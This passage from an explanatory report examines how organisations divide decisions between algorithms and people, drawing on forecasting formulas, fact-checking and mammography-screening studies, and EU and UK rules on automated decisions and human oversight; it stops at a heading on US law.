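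These are mathematical results based on simple models, not trials at petrol stations. A limit can also go out of date. If the price of crude oil jumps, last month's limit of $5.00 could make the station sell at a loss. A manager should therefore record how often her limit changes the price, and review the limit when that happens much more often than usual.

### Asking only for what the algorithm cannot see

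A surgeon may know about scar tissue that will slow down one particular operation. To use what she knows, a hospital could ask her how long each operation will take and average her forecast with the algorithm's. The question is how much weight each forecast should get. Let *σ*ₐ² and *σ*ₑ² be the error variances of the algorithm and the expert, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. If neither forecast is too high or too low on average, the best weight for the algorithm is

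*w* = (*σ*ₑ² − *ρ**σ*ₐ*σ*ₑ) / (*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ₑ² − 2*ρ**σ*ₐ*σ*ₑ)

The expert gets 1 − *w*, and the combined forecast has an error variance of

*w*²*σ*ₐ² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*ₑ² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρ**σ*ₐ*σ*ₑ

Suppose the algorithm's error variance is 100 and the surgeon's is 400, so their typical errors are 10 and 20 minutes.

| Correlation between errors | Algorithm's weight | Surgeon's weight | Combined error variance |
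|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 93.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

With independent errors, a forecaster who is much worse than the algorithm can still improve on it. The weights matter, because a simple average would have a variance of 125, which is higher than the algorithm's. With a correlation of 0.5, the surgeon's forecast adds nothing, and above 0.5 her weight in the formula becomes negative. The hospital has to estimate the correlation from past operations and may get it slightly wrong, so giving her zero weight would usually be safer than using a small negative one.

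Errors are often correlated because people and algorithms use the same facts. Averaging the estimates of more surgeons does not remove this shared error. If each surgeon has an error variance of 400 and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, the average of *n* surgeons has an error variance of 400 × (0.5 + 0.5/*n*), which never falls below 200. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) describes the same problem in forecasting panels, where the bias from shared information does not shrink as the panel grows.

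The hospital can do better by asking the surgeon only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information the algorithm does not use. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) suggest this question in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* and call the answer the *private information adjustment*. The surgeon might say "add 30 minutes for scar tissue" but would not adjust for the patient's age and weight, which the algorithm already uses.

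To see why this helps, take the example with a correlation of 0.25 and suppose that the errors come from these sources:

- Half of the algorithm's variance of 100 comes from scar tissue, which the surgeon can see. The other 50 comes from chance events that nobody can foresee.
- The surgeon's variance of 400 includes the same 50 from chance. Another 300 comes from using the recorded facts inconsistently, and 50 comes from misjudging the effect of scar tissue.

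If the hospital asks for the surgeon's full forecast, the 300 in noise variance obscures most of what she knows. The best weight for her forecast is only 0.125, and the combined error variance is 93.75. If the hospital asks only for her adjustment, the 300 disappears. The system should then apply half of each adjustment, because half of the adjustment's variance is real information and half is noise. This lowers the error variance to 75, a reduction four times as large as the one from her full forecast.

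Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the advantage grows when people use the shared facts less consistently and shrinks when they use their private information less consistently. The two questions work equally well for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions, though experts may be more consistent than either group.

The surgeon needs to see which facts the algorithm already uses, or she may adjust for the patient's weight a second time. The system should decide how much of her adjustment to apply, since people seem to be bad at this. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's in the same proportion every time, whether or not they know something useful. Suppose the algorithm predicts that an operation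 will take 120 minutes, and the surgeon always takes the midpoint between its forecast and hers. If she rightly expects scar tissue to add 40 minutes, her final forecast is 140 instead of 160. If she knows nothing extra but happens to guess 140, her final forecast is 130 instead of 120. She trusts herself too little in the first operation and too much in the second. A system can learn from past operations how much to rely on her adjustments. Her adjustments may add little, however, if the algorithm already decides the cases in which it is confident.

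### Advice in ordinary words

Language models let people give an algorithm advice in sentences instead of numbers. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works when a shop decides how much stock to order. They combined a language model with standard inventory software, which estimates demand from past sales and orders enough to bring stock up to a target level.

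They first ran both without people on 1,320 test cases, 600 of which used sales data from the clothing chain H&M. The score was the shop's profit divided by the profit it would have made by meeting all demand with no stock left over, so a perfect score is 1.

| Who chooses the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 |
| Language model estimates demand, software calculates the order | 0.501 |
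| Software recommends an order, language model makes the final decision | 0.538 |

The best arrangement depended on whether the software's assumptions held. Having the language model estimate demand and the software calculate the order worked best when deliveries always took the same time. This arrangement scored 0.218 when delivery times varied and some orders never arrived, because the software kept counting lost orders as stock on its way. The score was 0.385 when the language model made the final decision instead. But the language model sometimes treated random variation as a trend, and it hardly changed its orders when running out of stock became more costly. The software did best alone when demand was steady.

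The researchers then ran a classroom experiment in which 69 people managed the stock of three products. Each person worked under three arrangements, matched to the products at random.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Software recommends, person decides | 0.466 |
| Software and language model recommend, person decides | 0.534 |
| Language model decides, person can give written guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
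| Software alone, on the same products | 0.376 |
| Software and language model, no person | 0.482 |

The language model scored no better with a person's written guidance than it did alone, while people who made the final decision themselves scored significantly higher. They noticed lost orders that the language model had missed, responded to sudden changes in demand and ordered fewer blazers for the summer. People giving guidance could comment only once every four periods, which may have been too late to correct a bad order. Baek and colleagues accept that a stronger model or more frequent guidance could change the result.

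People with the language model scored about 10% higher than people without it or the model without people, whichever did better. This looks like synergy, although the study did not measure people working entirely alone, because those without the language model still had the software's recommendations.

The same average could also arise if weak players copy the AI and strong ones ignore it, in which case nobody does better than both the AI and their own unaided decisions. Baek and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing how the scores were spread. If 80% of people would score below some level using the better of their own decisions and the AI's, but only 20% score below it when working with the AI, at least 60% must have gained. They estimate that at least 30% to 60% of players gained, depending on the product. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method uses the largest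 gap between two groups of only about 20 people each, and chance alone can produce a gap of around 20 percentage points. The average gain per person was clearly positive for only one of the three products.

So the experiment supports leaving the final decision to people in a game with sudden changes and lost deliveries. But the players had no money at stake, and the game had only three products. A firm with thousands of products would also have to pay people to check each order.

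### Experts who know how their reports count

Once experts know how a system uses their reports, they may change what they report. If a nurse learns that patients who score 7 or more get a bed, she may give a 7 to a patient she would otherwise have given a 6. A surgeon whose adjustments count for half may ask for 80 extra minutes when she wants 40. If the system then learns to count her adjustments for only a quarter, she may ask for 160. Her reports still contain information, but if the system uses one weight for everybody, a colleague who keeps answering honestly will get too little extra time.

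A fixed rule may get no useful information from people who want a particular result. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) studies this problem mathematically, with lending and bail among the possible applications. Suppose every loan applicant wants as much money as possible. If a fixed rule lends more to people who say they are good risks, every applicant can say so, and the lender learns nothing. In the model, the lender can guarantee itself a better result by letting a person decide some of the cases. That person works out what each applicant's report reveals and acts on it, which makes exaggeration less attractive. In the best arrangement, the person decides only a few cases.

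This is a reason to keep some human decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate, but it depends on strong assumptions. The model excludes the outcome in which everybody sends the same report, and it assumes that applicants and lenders reason perfectly about each other. In its simplest example, applicants reveal the truth in reverse, with good risks calling themselves bad and vice versa, and real loan officers are unlikely to decode that.

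An organisation can also reward experts for accuracy. Wu (2025) explains that under a *proper scoring rule*, a person gets her best expected score by reporting what she really believes. In one such rule, the penalty is (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she reports 70%. If she reports 90%, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

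The reward works only if she cares more about her score than about the decision, and only if someone later observes the outcome. A nurse may accept a lower score to get her patient a bed. In that case, it is safer to ask her for facts that a colleague can check, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, than for a rating of how ill the patient seems.

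## Dividing cases between automation and people

Even an algorithm that includes everything its builders could learn from the staff will usually be better than they are at some cases and worse at others. Selective automation makes use of this by dividing the cases between them. The basic rule is to automate a case if the algorithm's expected accuracy on it is higher than that of the person who would otherwise decide. (Experiments that divided the work also showed more synergy than others in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.)

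In practice, expected accuracy means the share of similar past cases that the person or the algorithm got right, because nobody can observe it on a single case. The following invented example compares a hospital's doctors with its algorithm on 100 scans of each kind.

| Kind of scan | Algorithm right | Doctors right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 98 | 95 | Algorithm |
| Blurred image | 60 | 55 | Algorithm |
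| Unusual anatomy | 70 | 85 | Doctors |
| Patient whose symptoms matter | 90 | 96 | Doctors |

Of the 400 scans, the algorithm alone gets 318 right, the doctors alone get 331, and following the basic rule gets 339 (98 + 60 + 85 + 96).

Low confidence is a sign that the algorithm may be wrong, but it does not show that a person would do better, so the simpler rule of referring every low-confidence case can give worse results. If the hospital refers everything below 80%, the doctors get the blurred images and the unusual anatomy, and the total is 98 + 55 + 85 + 90 = 328 correct answers, fewer than if the doctors handled every case. The blurred images are hard for everyone, and referring them loses five correct answers. The algorithm keeps the last group because it is 90% sure, but the doctors do better there because they can ask the patient questions.

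### From rejecting a case to learning to defer

The confidence rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and published its mathematics in 1957 and 1970. Let an error cost 1 and let *d* be the cost of rejecting a character so that a clerk can read it. If *p* is the machine's probability for its best answer, it should reject the character when

1 − *p* > *d*

If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, *d* is 0.2 and the machine rejects every character for which its confidence is below 80%. The rule accounts for the clerk only through *d*, which is the same for every character. This is reasonable for printed characters, because a clerk can read almost all of them, but it poorly describes doctors who are right on 55% of one kind of scan and 96% of another.

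In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described a method called *learning to defer*, which trains a model to take account of the person who would receive its difficult cases. The model can then hand over the cases that this person handles well and keep those on which the person is inaccurate or biased. The researchers tested the method with simulated decision-makers, so the results are weak evidence about real judges or doctors.

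In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found a way to train such a model so that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, it learns the basic rule. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives a score to each answer and to deferring, and the scores add up to 1. For each past case, let *s* be its score for the correct answer, *s*₀ its score for deferring, and *e* equal 1 if the expert was right and 0 if she was wrong. Training minimises the average of

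−log *s* − *e* log *s*₀

The first term rewards the model for a high score on the correct answer. The second rewards it for deferring, only on cases the expert got right. Among cases where answer *k* is correct with probability *p*ₖ and the expert is right with probability *q*, the best scores are *p*ₖ/(1 + *q*) for each answer and *q*/(1 + *q*) for deferring. Deferring therefore gets the highest score exactly when *q* is larger than every *p*ₖ.

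For example, suppose certain scans show a disease 70% of the time and the expert reads them correctly 80% of the time. The best scores are 0.39 for "disease", 0.17 for "no disease" and 0.44 for deferring, so the model defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the scores would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model would decide.

An algorithm that decides which cases to pass to an expert must be trained on many cases where both the expert's own answer and the correct answer are known. Few organisations have such data. The data also show how she decided in the past, when she saw every kind of case and perhaps had no algorithm to consult. She may decide differently once she sees the algorithm's view and only the cases it passes on.

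### The accuracy of a person who sees the AI's probability

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how accurate people are when they have already seen the AI's prediction. The method is for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. Let *x* be the AI's probability that the statement is true. The probabilities must be calibrated at every value, so that, for example, 70% of the statements given a 70% probability are true.

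If the AI decides, it answers "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below. It is then right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees *x* answers correctly. The organisation should automate the case when

max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

Two invented cases show how this works.

- The AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, and people who see that figure are right 88% of the time. So *x* = 0.95 and *V* = 0.88. The AI should decide, which gives seven more correct answers per 100 such statements.
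- The AI gives a statement a 60% chance, and people who see that figure are right 72% of the time. So *x* = 0.60 and *V* = 0.72. A person should decide, which gives 12 more correct answers per 100.

In the first case, people could have been right 95% of the time by copying the AI. Whenever *V* is below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), people are using the AI's output badly.

The organisation can use *V* without knowing why people perform as they do, because *V* already reflects their private information, their biases and any tendency to stop checking when the AI's confidence is high. An analyst can estimate *V* by showing people calibrated probabilities for many cases with known answers and plotting their accuracy against *x*. If the staff already see such probabilities, past records may be enough.

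The shape of the curve also helps to decide how precisely to report probabilities to people. Suppose they are right 66% of the time when they see a probability of 40%, 62% when they see 50%, and 70% when they see 60%. If 40% and 60% cases are equally common, showing exact figures gives an accuracy of 68%, while describing every case as "about 50%" lowers it to 62%. Exact probabilities are best when the curve is *convex*, meaning that it sags in the middle, as it does here. If precise figures make people lazy enough, the curve can bend the other way, and a vaguer message then works better.

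All of this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. They should be equally accurate whether the cases labelled "50%" are all even chances or a mixture of 40% and 60% cases. The method still sorts cases by the AI's confidence, but it sets the cutoffs by measuring what people do on each side of them. If people are unusually good at one type of case, the organisation can estimate a separate curve for it.

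### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements from a database that other researchers had built from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. It had no internet access, but participants could look things up. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and the more accurate the probabilities they gave, the better their chance of winning a further $20.

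In the first stage, 1,501 American adults judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's probability for every one. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone, but how they compared depended on the AI's probability. When it was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than a coin toss. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI.

The researchers used this curve to design and predict the results of several arrangements, then compared five of them on about 2,000 new participants.

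| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
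| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

(The 73.5% is what people achieved in the first stage, which used the same arrangement.)

The best arrangement was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, so people added something. It was also 2.6 points more accurate than people who decided every case with the AI's advice. But once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its view of the others raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People do about equally well whether the AI's figure is 45% or 60%, because mid-range figures give them little information.

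When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's view raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. Most of that gain came from cases where the AI was confident, which it would have decided better by itself. An employer who can automate those cases may not need to build a system to advise staff on the rest. In this experiment, hiding the AI's view also saved more labour, because the best version of that arrangement automated a slightly wider range of cases. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the AI's advice. Averaged over all statements, including the automated ones, that fell to 20 seconds with the first arrangement in the table and 16 with the second.

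Combining forecasts, as in the surgeon's example, would not have helped much either. A formula that used both the AI's probability and each participant's own estimate was right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best arrangement.

Participants did badly on the confident cases mainly because they overrated what they knew. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ideal use of both sources would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting people's overconfidence would have provided 1.7 of those points, and correcting the weight they gave to the AI only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance, but this seems to have done little harm.

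In an interview by Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring explains that the radiologists in the earlier experiment, who gave the AI too little weight, were better judges of their own evidence. Compared with working without AI, they were more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. A hospital might therefore do better to hide the AI's uncertain predictions, although showing them did not measurably harm the fact-checkers. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while the reverse may be true of amateurs. Two experiments are not enough to establish this.

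### The same rule with a better AI

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They reused the curve from the first stage, so they needed no new participants, and ran the new model on a sample of 5,000 statements to get its probabilities.

| AI | AI alone | People decide everything and see its probability | Best division | Share of cases sent to people |
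|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

People would still decide about one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4 before rounding. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely gives a probability close to 50%, so most of the statements it refers to people lie near the cutoffs, where people and the AI are almost equally accurate. For every 10,000 statements, people would check about 1,390 and add about 40 correct answers, or one for every 35 checks. Checks averaged 47 seconds in the first stage, so each extra correct answer would take nearly half an hour of work. A newspaper might consider that worthwhile for a serious allegation, but probably not for the year a bridge opened.

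Having people decide every case would be much worse. It would have slightly improved on GPT-4o alone, but it would lower accuracy by 3.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search. An arrangement that helped in 2024 can therefore lower accuracy two years later, even with the same staff.

These are predictions that assume people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one. The database is also a questionable standard for measuring such an accurate model. When the researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol and the database disagreed, they found the database wrong or ambiguous on 12. The model's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and the human contribution to accuracy is harder to measure.

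The participants were also ordinary adults checking politically neutral statements with answers in a database. They had little information beyond what they could find on the web, which GPT-5.6 Sol can search too. A loan officer who has met the applicant may add much more and may know better when to trust her own judgment. Other organisations can use the method, but they have to measure their own curve.

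### Mammograms

In breast screening, accuracy alone is a poor guide to which cases to automate. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer, so a system that cleared everyone would be right more than 99% of the time but miss every cancer. A screening programme has to compare the expected harm of each decision instead.

Suppose a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless recall for more tests. A radiologist would catch three quarters of the cancers and needlessly recall 1.5% of healthy women. For a woman whose chance of cancer is *p*, clearing her automatically has an expected harm of 100*p*. Sending her scan to the radiologist has an expected harm of 25*p* + 0.015(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 0.0002, so the AI should clear a woman without a radiologist only if her risk is below about 1 in 5,000. Counting the cost of the radiologist's time would raise that limit.

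An older test on past scans shows that an AI can be useful for dividing cases even if it is worse than radiologists on average. According to Health Imaging, the system, made by Vara, refers a scan to a radiologist when its confidence is too low to clear the scan. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives the results. Sensitivity is the share of cancers a reader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy women the reader clears.

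| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Cases divided between them | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but dividing the scans between them worked better than using either alone. Some of the gain may have come from the AI also helping radiologists with the scans they read.

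Stronger evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read scans scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

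The AI therefore decided only how many radiologists would read each scan. There was always at least one, and radiologists still decided which women to recall.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, and The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* adds the number of cancers found at screening. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a woman's clear scan, before her next screening or within two years.

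| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded. It did not show that AI reduces them, despite headlines about a 12% cut, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

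The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the two years afterwards. Because the two groups were similar at the start, most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light in that time without AI. Radiologists may have caught some of them early enough to save a life, while others might never have caused harm. It is impossible to tell from the counts how many were of each kind. Even so, similar or better screening with 44% less reading is a good result for a health service short of radiologists.

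If a radiologist still reads every scan, replacing double reading can save at most half of the work, so MASAI is already close to the limit. To save more, a programme has to let the AI clear some women without a radiologist. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe an analysis of 30,724 past examinations in Norway which suggests that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could cut reading by about 70% but miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In MASAI's Swedish control group, 2.7% would be about seven cancers. Past scans can't show whether radiologists would use the time they saved to find seven others.

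Britain is being more cautious, although it has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. The NHS has begun recruiting for a trial of nearly 700,000 women, to see whether one specialist can replace two for most scans. A specialist will still see every scan, as NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* explains. The trial will compare an AI that grades scans before the specialists read them with one that examines them afterwards, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*

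### Miscalibration

The rule for dividing cases goes wrong if the AI's probabilities are inaccurate. In the first hypothetical case, the AI gave a probability of 95% and people were right 88% of the time. If only 85% of such statements are true, automating them produces three fewer correct answers per 100 than leaving them to people, instead of seven more.

An analyst can correct the probabilities by grouping past cases with similar raw scores and replacing each score with the share of cases in its group that turned out to be true. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 200 groups. This calibration can fail when an organisation uses the algorithm somewhere new. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies to 2025, found that an AI ranks a woman with cancer above a woman without it about 89% of the time on average, but the figure in a new screening programme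 could plausibly lie between 73% and 96%. Given this variation, a hospital should check the probabilities on its own patients first.

Good calibration overall can also hide a local failure. If the AI is right on 98% of its confident cases at nine clinics and 68% at a tenth of the same size, its average accuracy is still 95%. The failure at the tenth clinic will go unnoticed if nobody looks at those cases. The organisation can have people check a random sample of automated decisions at each clinic. With 400 checks, it can estimate an accuracy of 95% to within about two percentage points.

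### A harder caseload for staff

When the AI decides the cases it can classify with high confidence, the cases left for people are harder on average. In the fact-checking experiment, people working without the AI judged 68.9% of all statements correctly, but only about 64% of those in the AI's uncertain range. A manager who expects staff to match their earlier average on the referred cases will overestimate the benefit of referral, and may blame the staff for the lower accuracy.

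Dividing cases also changes the base rate among those that people see. If eight in 1,000 women have cancer and an AI correctly clears 600 healthy women, the radiologists get the other 400 scans, including all eight cancers. This raises the rate from 0.8% to 2%, and a radiologist who still expects the old rate will be too ready to dismiss a faint shadow. The fact-checkers did not have this problem because the researchers told them what share of the referred statements were true.

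The experiment took most participants less than an hour, so it cannot show how months of handling only hard cases would affect people. They might get tired or lose skills they used to practise on easy cases. An organisation should therefore measure *V* again after the change, on the cases that people now receive.

### More referrals than people have time for

People's accuracy also depends on how much time they have. Suppose an algorithm refers 300 cases a day to staff, and it would have been right on 60% of them. Staff are right 72% of the time when they can handle a case properly, but they only have time to do that for 200 cases. If they rush through all 300, their accuracy falls to 62% and they get 186 right. If the algorithm refers only 200 and decides the other 100 itself, staff get 144 right and the algorithm gets 60 right, for a total of 204.

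The organisation should refer the cases where a person's accuracy most exceeds the algorithm's, which may not be the cases the algorithm is least sure of. Referring a case with *x* = 0.60 and *V* = 0.72 raises accuracy by 12 points, while referring one with *x* = 0.52 and *V* = 0.55 raises it by only three, even though the algorithm is less sure of the second case. If some cases take much longer than others, staff should start with those that gain the most accuracy per minute.

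It is hard to predict from other organisations' experience how many cases AI can handle alone. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that the share of chest X-rays AI could sort without a radiologist ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies, largely because the patients differed. In breast screening, the effect on recalls depends heavily on the AI's role. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that using AI to sort scans reduced recalls by 11% on average. When the AI acted as an independent reader, the change ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise, depending partly on how the programme settled disagreements.

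Settling disagreements between people and an algorithm can take up the time of the most experienced staff. In the study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers had to review a scan again whenever the AI flagged a woman for recall whom the human readers had cleared. A hospital that counts only the routine readings it saves would leave this extra work out of its plans.

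Delays also grow quickly as staff approach their limit. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and the average time from referral to decision is 1/(*c* − *a*) hours, where *c* is the number of cases that staff can handle in an hour and *a* is the number that arrive. If staff can handle 10 cases an hour, the average is 30 minutes when 8 arrive and two hours when 9.5 do. A small change in the algorithm's cutoff can therefore cause a long backlog.

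Before an organisation starts referring cases from an algorithm to people, it has to decide what happens to those that nobody has time to review. A suspicious mammogram can wait a day for a radiologist, but a bank's algorithm has to approve or refuse a card payment while the customer is at the till, even when a person would have judged it better.

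## What the law requires of human decision-makers

Several laws restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, so a lender may have to involve a person even if it finds that its algorithm decides better than its staff. Some of these laws require a person to act before the decision takes effect. Others let the computer decide, as long as a person reviews the case afterwards if the applicant asks.

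### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has invoked the right.

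An organisation may automate such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

In all three cases, the person must at least be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

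A lender cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR merely by having an employee click "approve". Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. If an employee approves every recommendation in four seconds, a regulator would therefore probably still consider the decisions solely automated.

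### When a score counts as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA case, after a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

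The EU court held that calculating the score was a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a consumer's application when the score was too low. The EU court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave people unprotected. Under that reading, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The German court still had to determine whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

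After this ruling, a company that sells scores cannot assume that Article 22 applies only to its customers, even if the customers' staff sign every decision. The ruling is less clear about a bank that calculates its own scores, because the bank could explain them.

The court did not say what share of refusals makes reliance "strong", and even a high share is weak evidence of reliance, because loan officers who read every file carefully might also refuse nearly everyone with a very low score. A lender could measure reliance by hiding the score in a random sample of cases. If officers refuse 95% of low-scoring applicants when they see the score, then the score changes few decisions if they refuse 90% without it, but many if they refuse only 50%.

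### The proposal to relax Article 22

In 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels and opposes the change, the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

The member states seem to have rejected the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reported that an early compromise text no longer appeared to contain them. The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists the main GDPR amendments without mentioning Article 22. Negotiations can begin only when the European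 Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until a new law takes effect, organisations have to follow Article 22 as it stands.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR restricts what organisations may automate, while the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, regulates the systems themselves. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and dismissal, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, as well as AI in certain products such as medical devices.

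Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
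- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Organisations that use these systems must also give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14's warning about over-reliance is unusual in a law, but it calls only for awareness and doesn't specify what share of the system's errors an overseer must catch. An overseer can know about automation bias and still miss most of those errors, as people in several experiments did. A cautious employer could measure an overseer's performance by planting cases with known mistakes and counting how many she corrects.

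Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Depending on the risk, it may be enough for a supervisor to monitor the system and step in on unusual cases. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bank could therefore satisfy Article 14 by having a supervisor watch an automatic loan system, but it would still need to meet one of the three exceptions in Article 22.

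The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Member states confirmed a compromise text in May 2026 (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*), and the EU adopted the amendments on 29 June. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

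### Britain's change of default

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been in force since February 2026. Significant automated decisions are now generally lawful if the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Such decisions are still banned, with exceptions, if they use sensitive data.

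British law differs most from EU law when automation is convenient but not necessary. Suppose a company could easily have staff decide which applicants to interview, but a model is cheaper. In the EU, the company would struggle to show that automation was necessary for a contract. In Britain, it doesn't have to show this if it uses no sensitive data and offers rejected applicants a proper review.

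The British rules define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an organisation assessing whether its reviewers' involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling determines the decision. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, as in credit scoring. An organisation will therefore find it harder to argue that its reviewer is meaningfully involved if a score largely determines the outcome.

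### Dismissals and insurance denials in the United States

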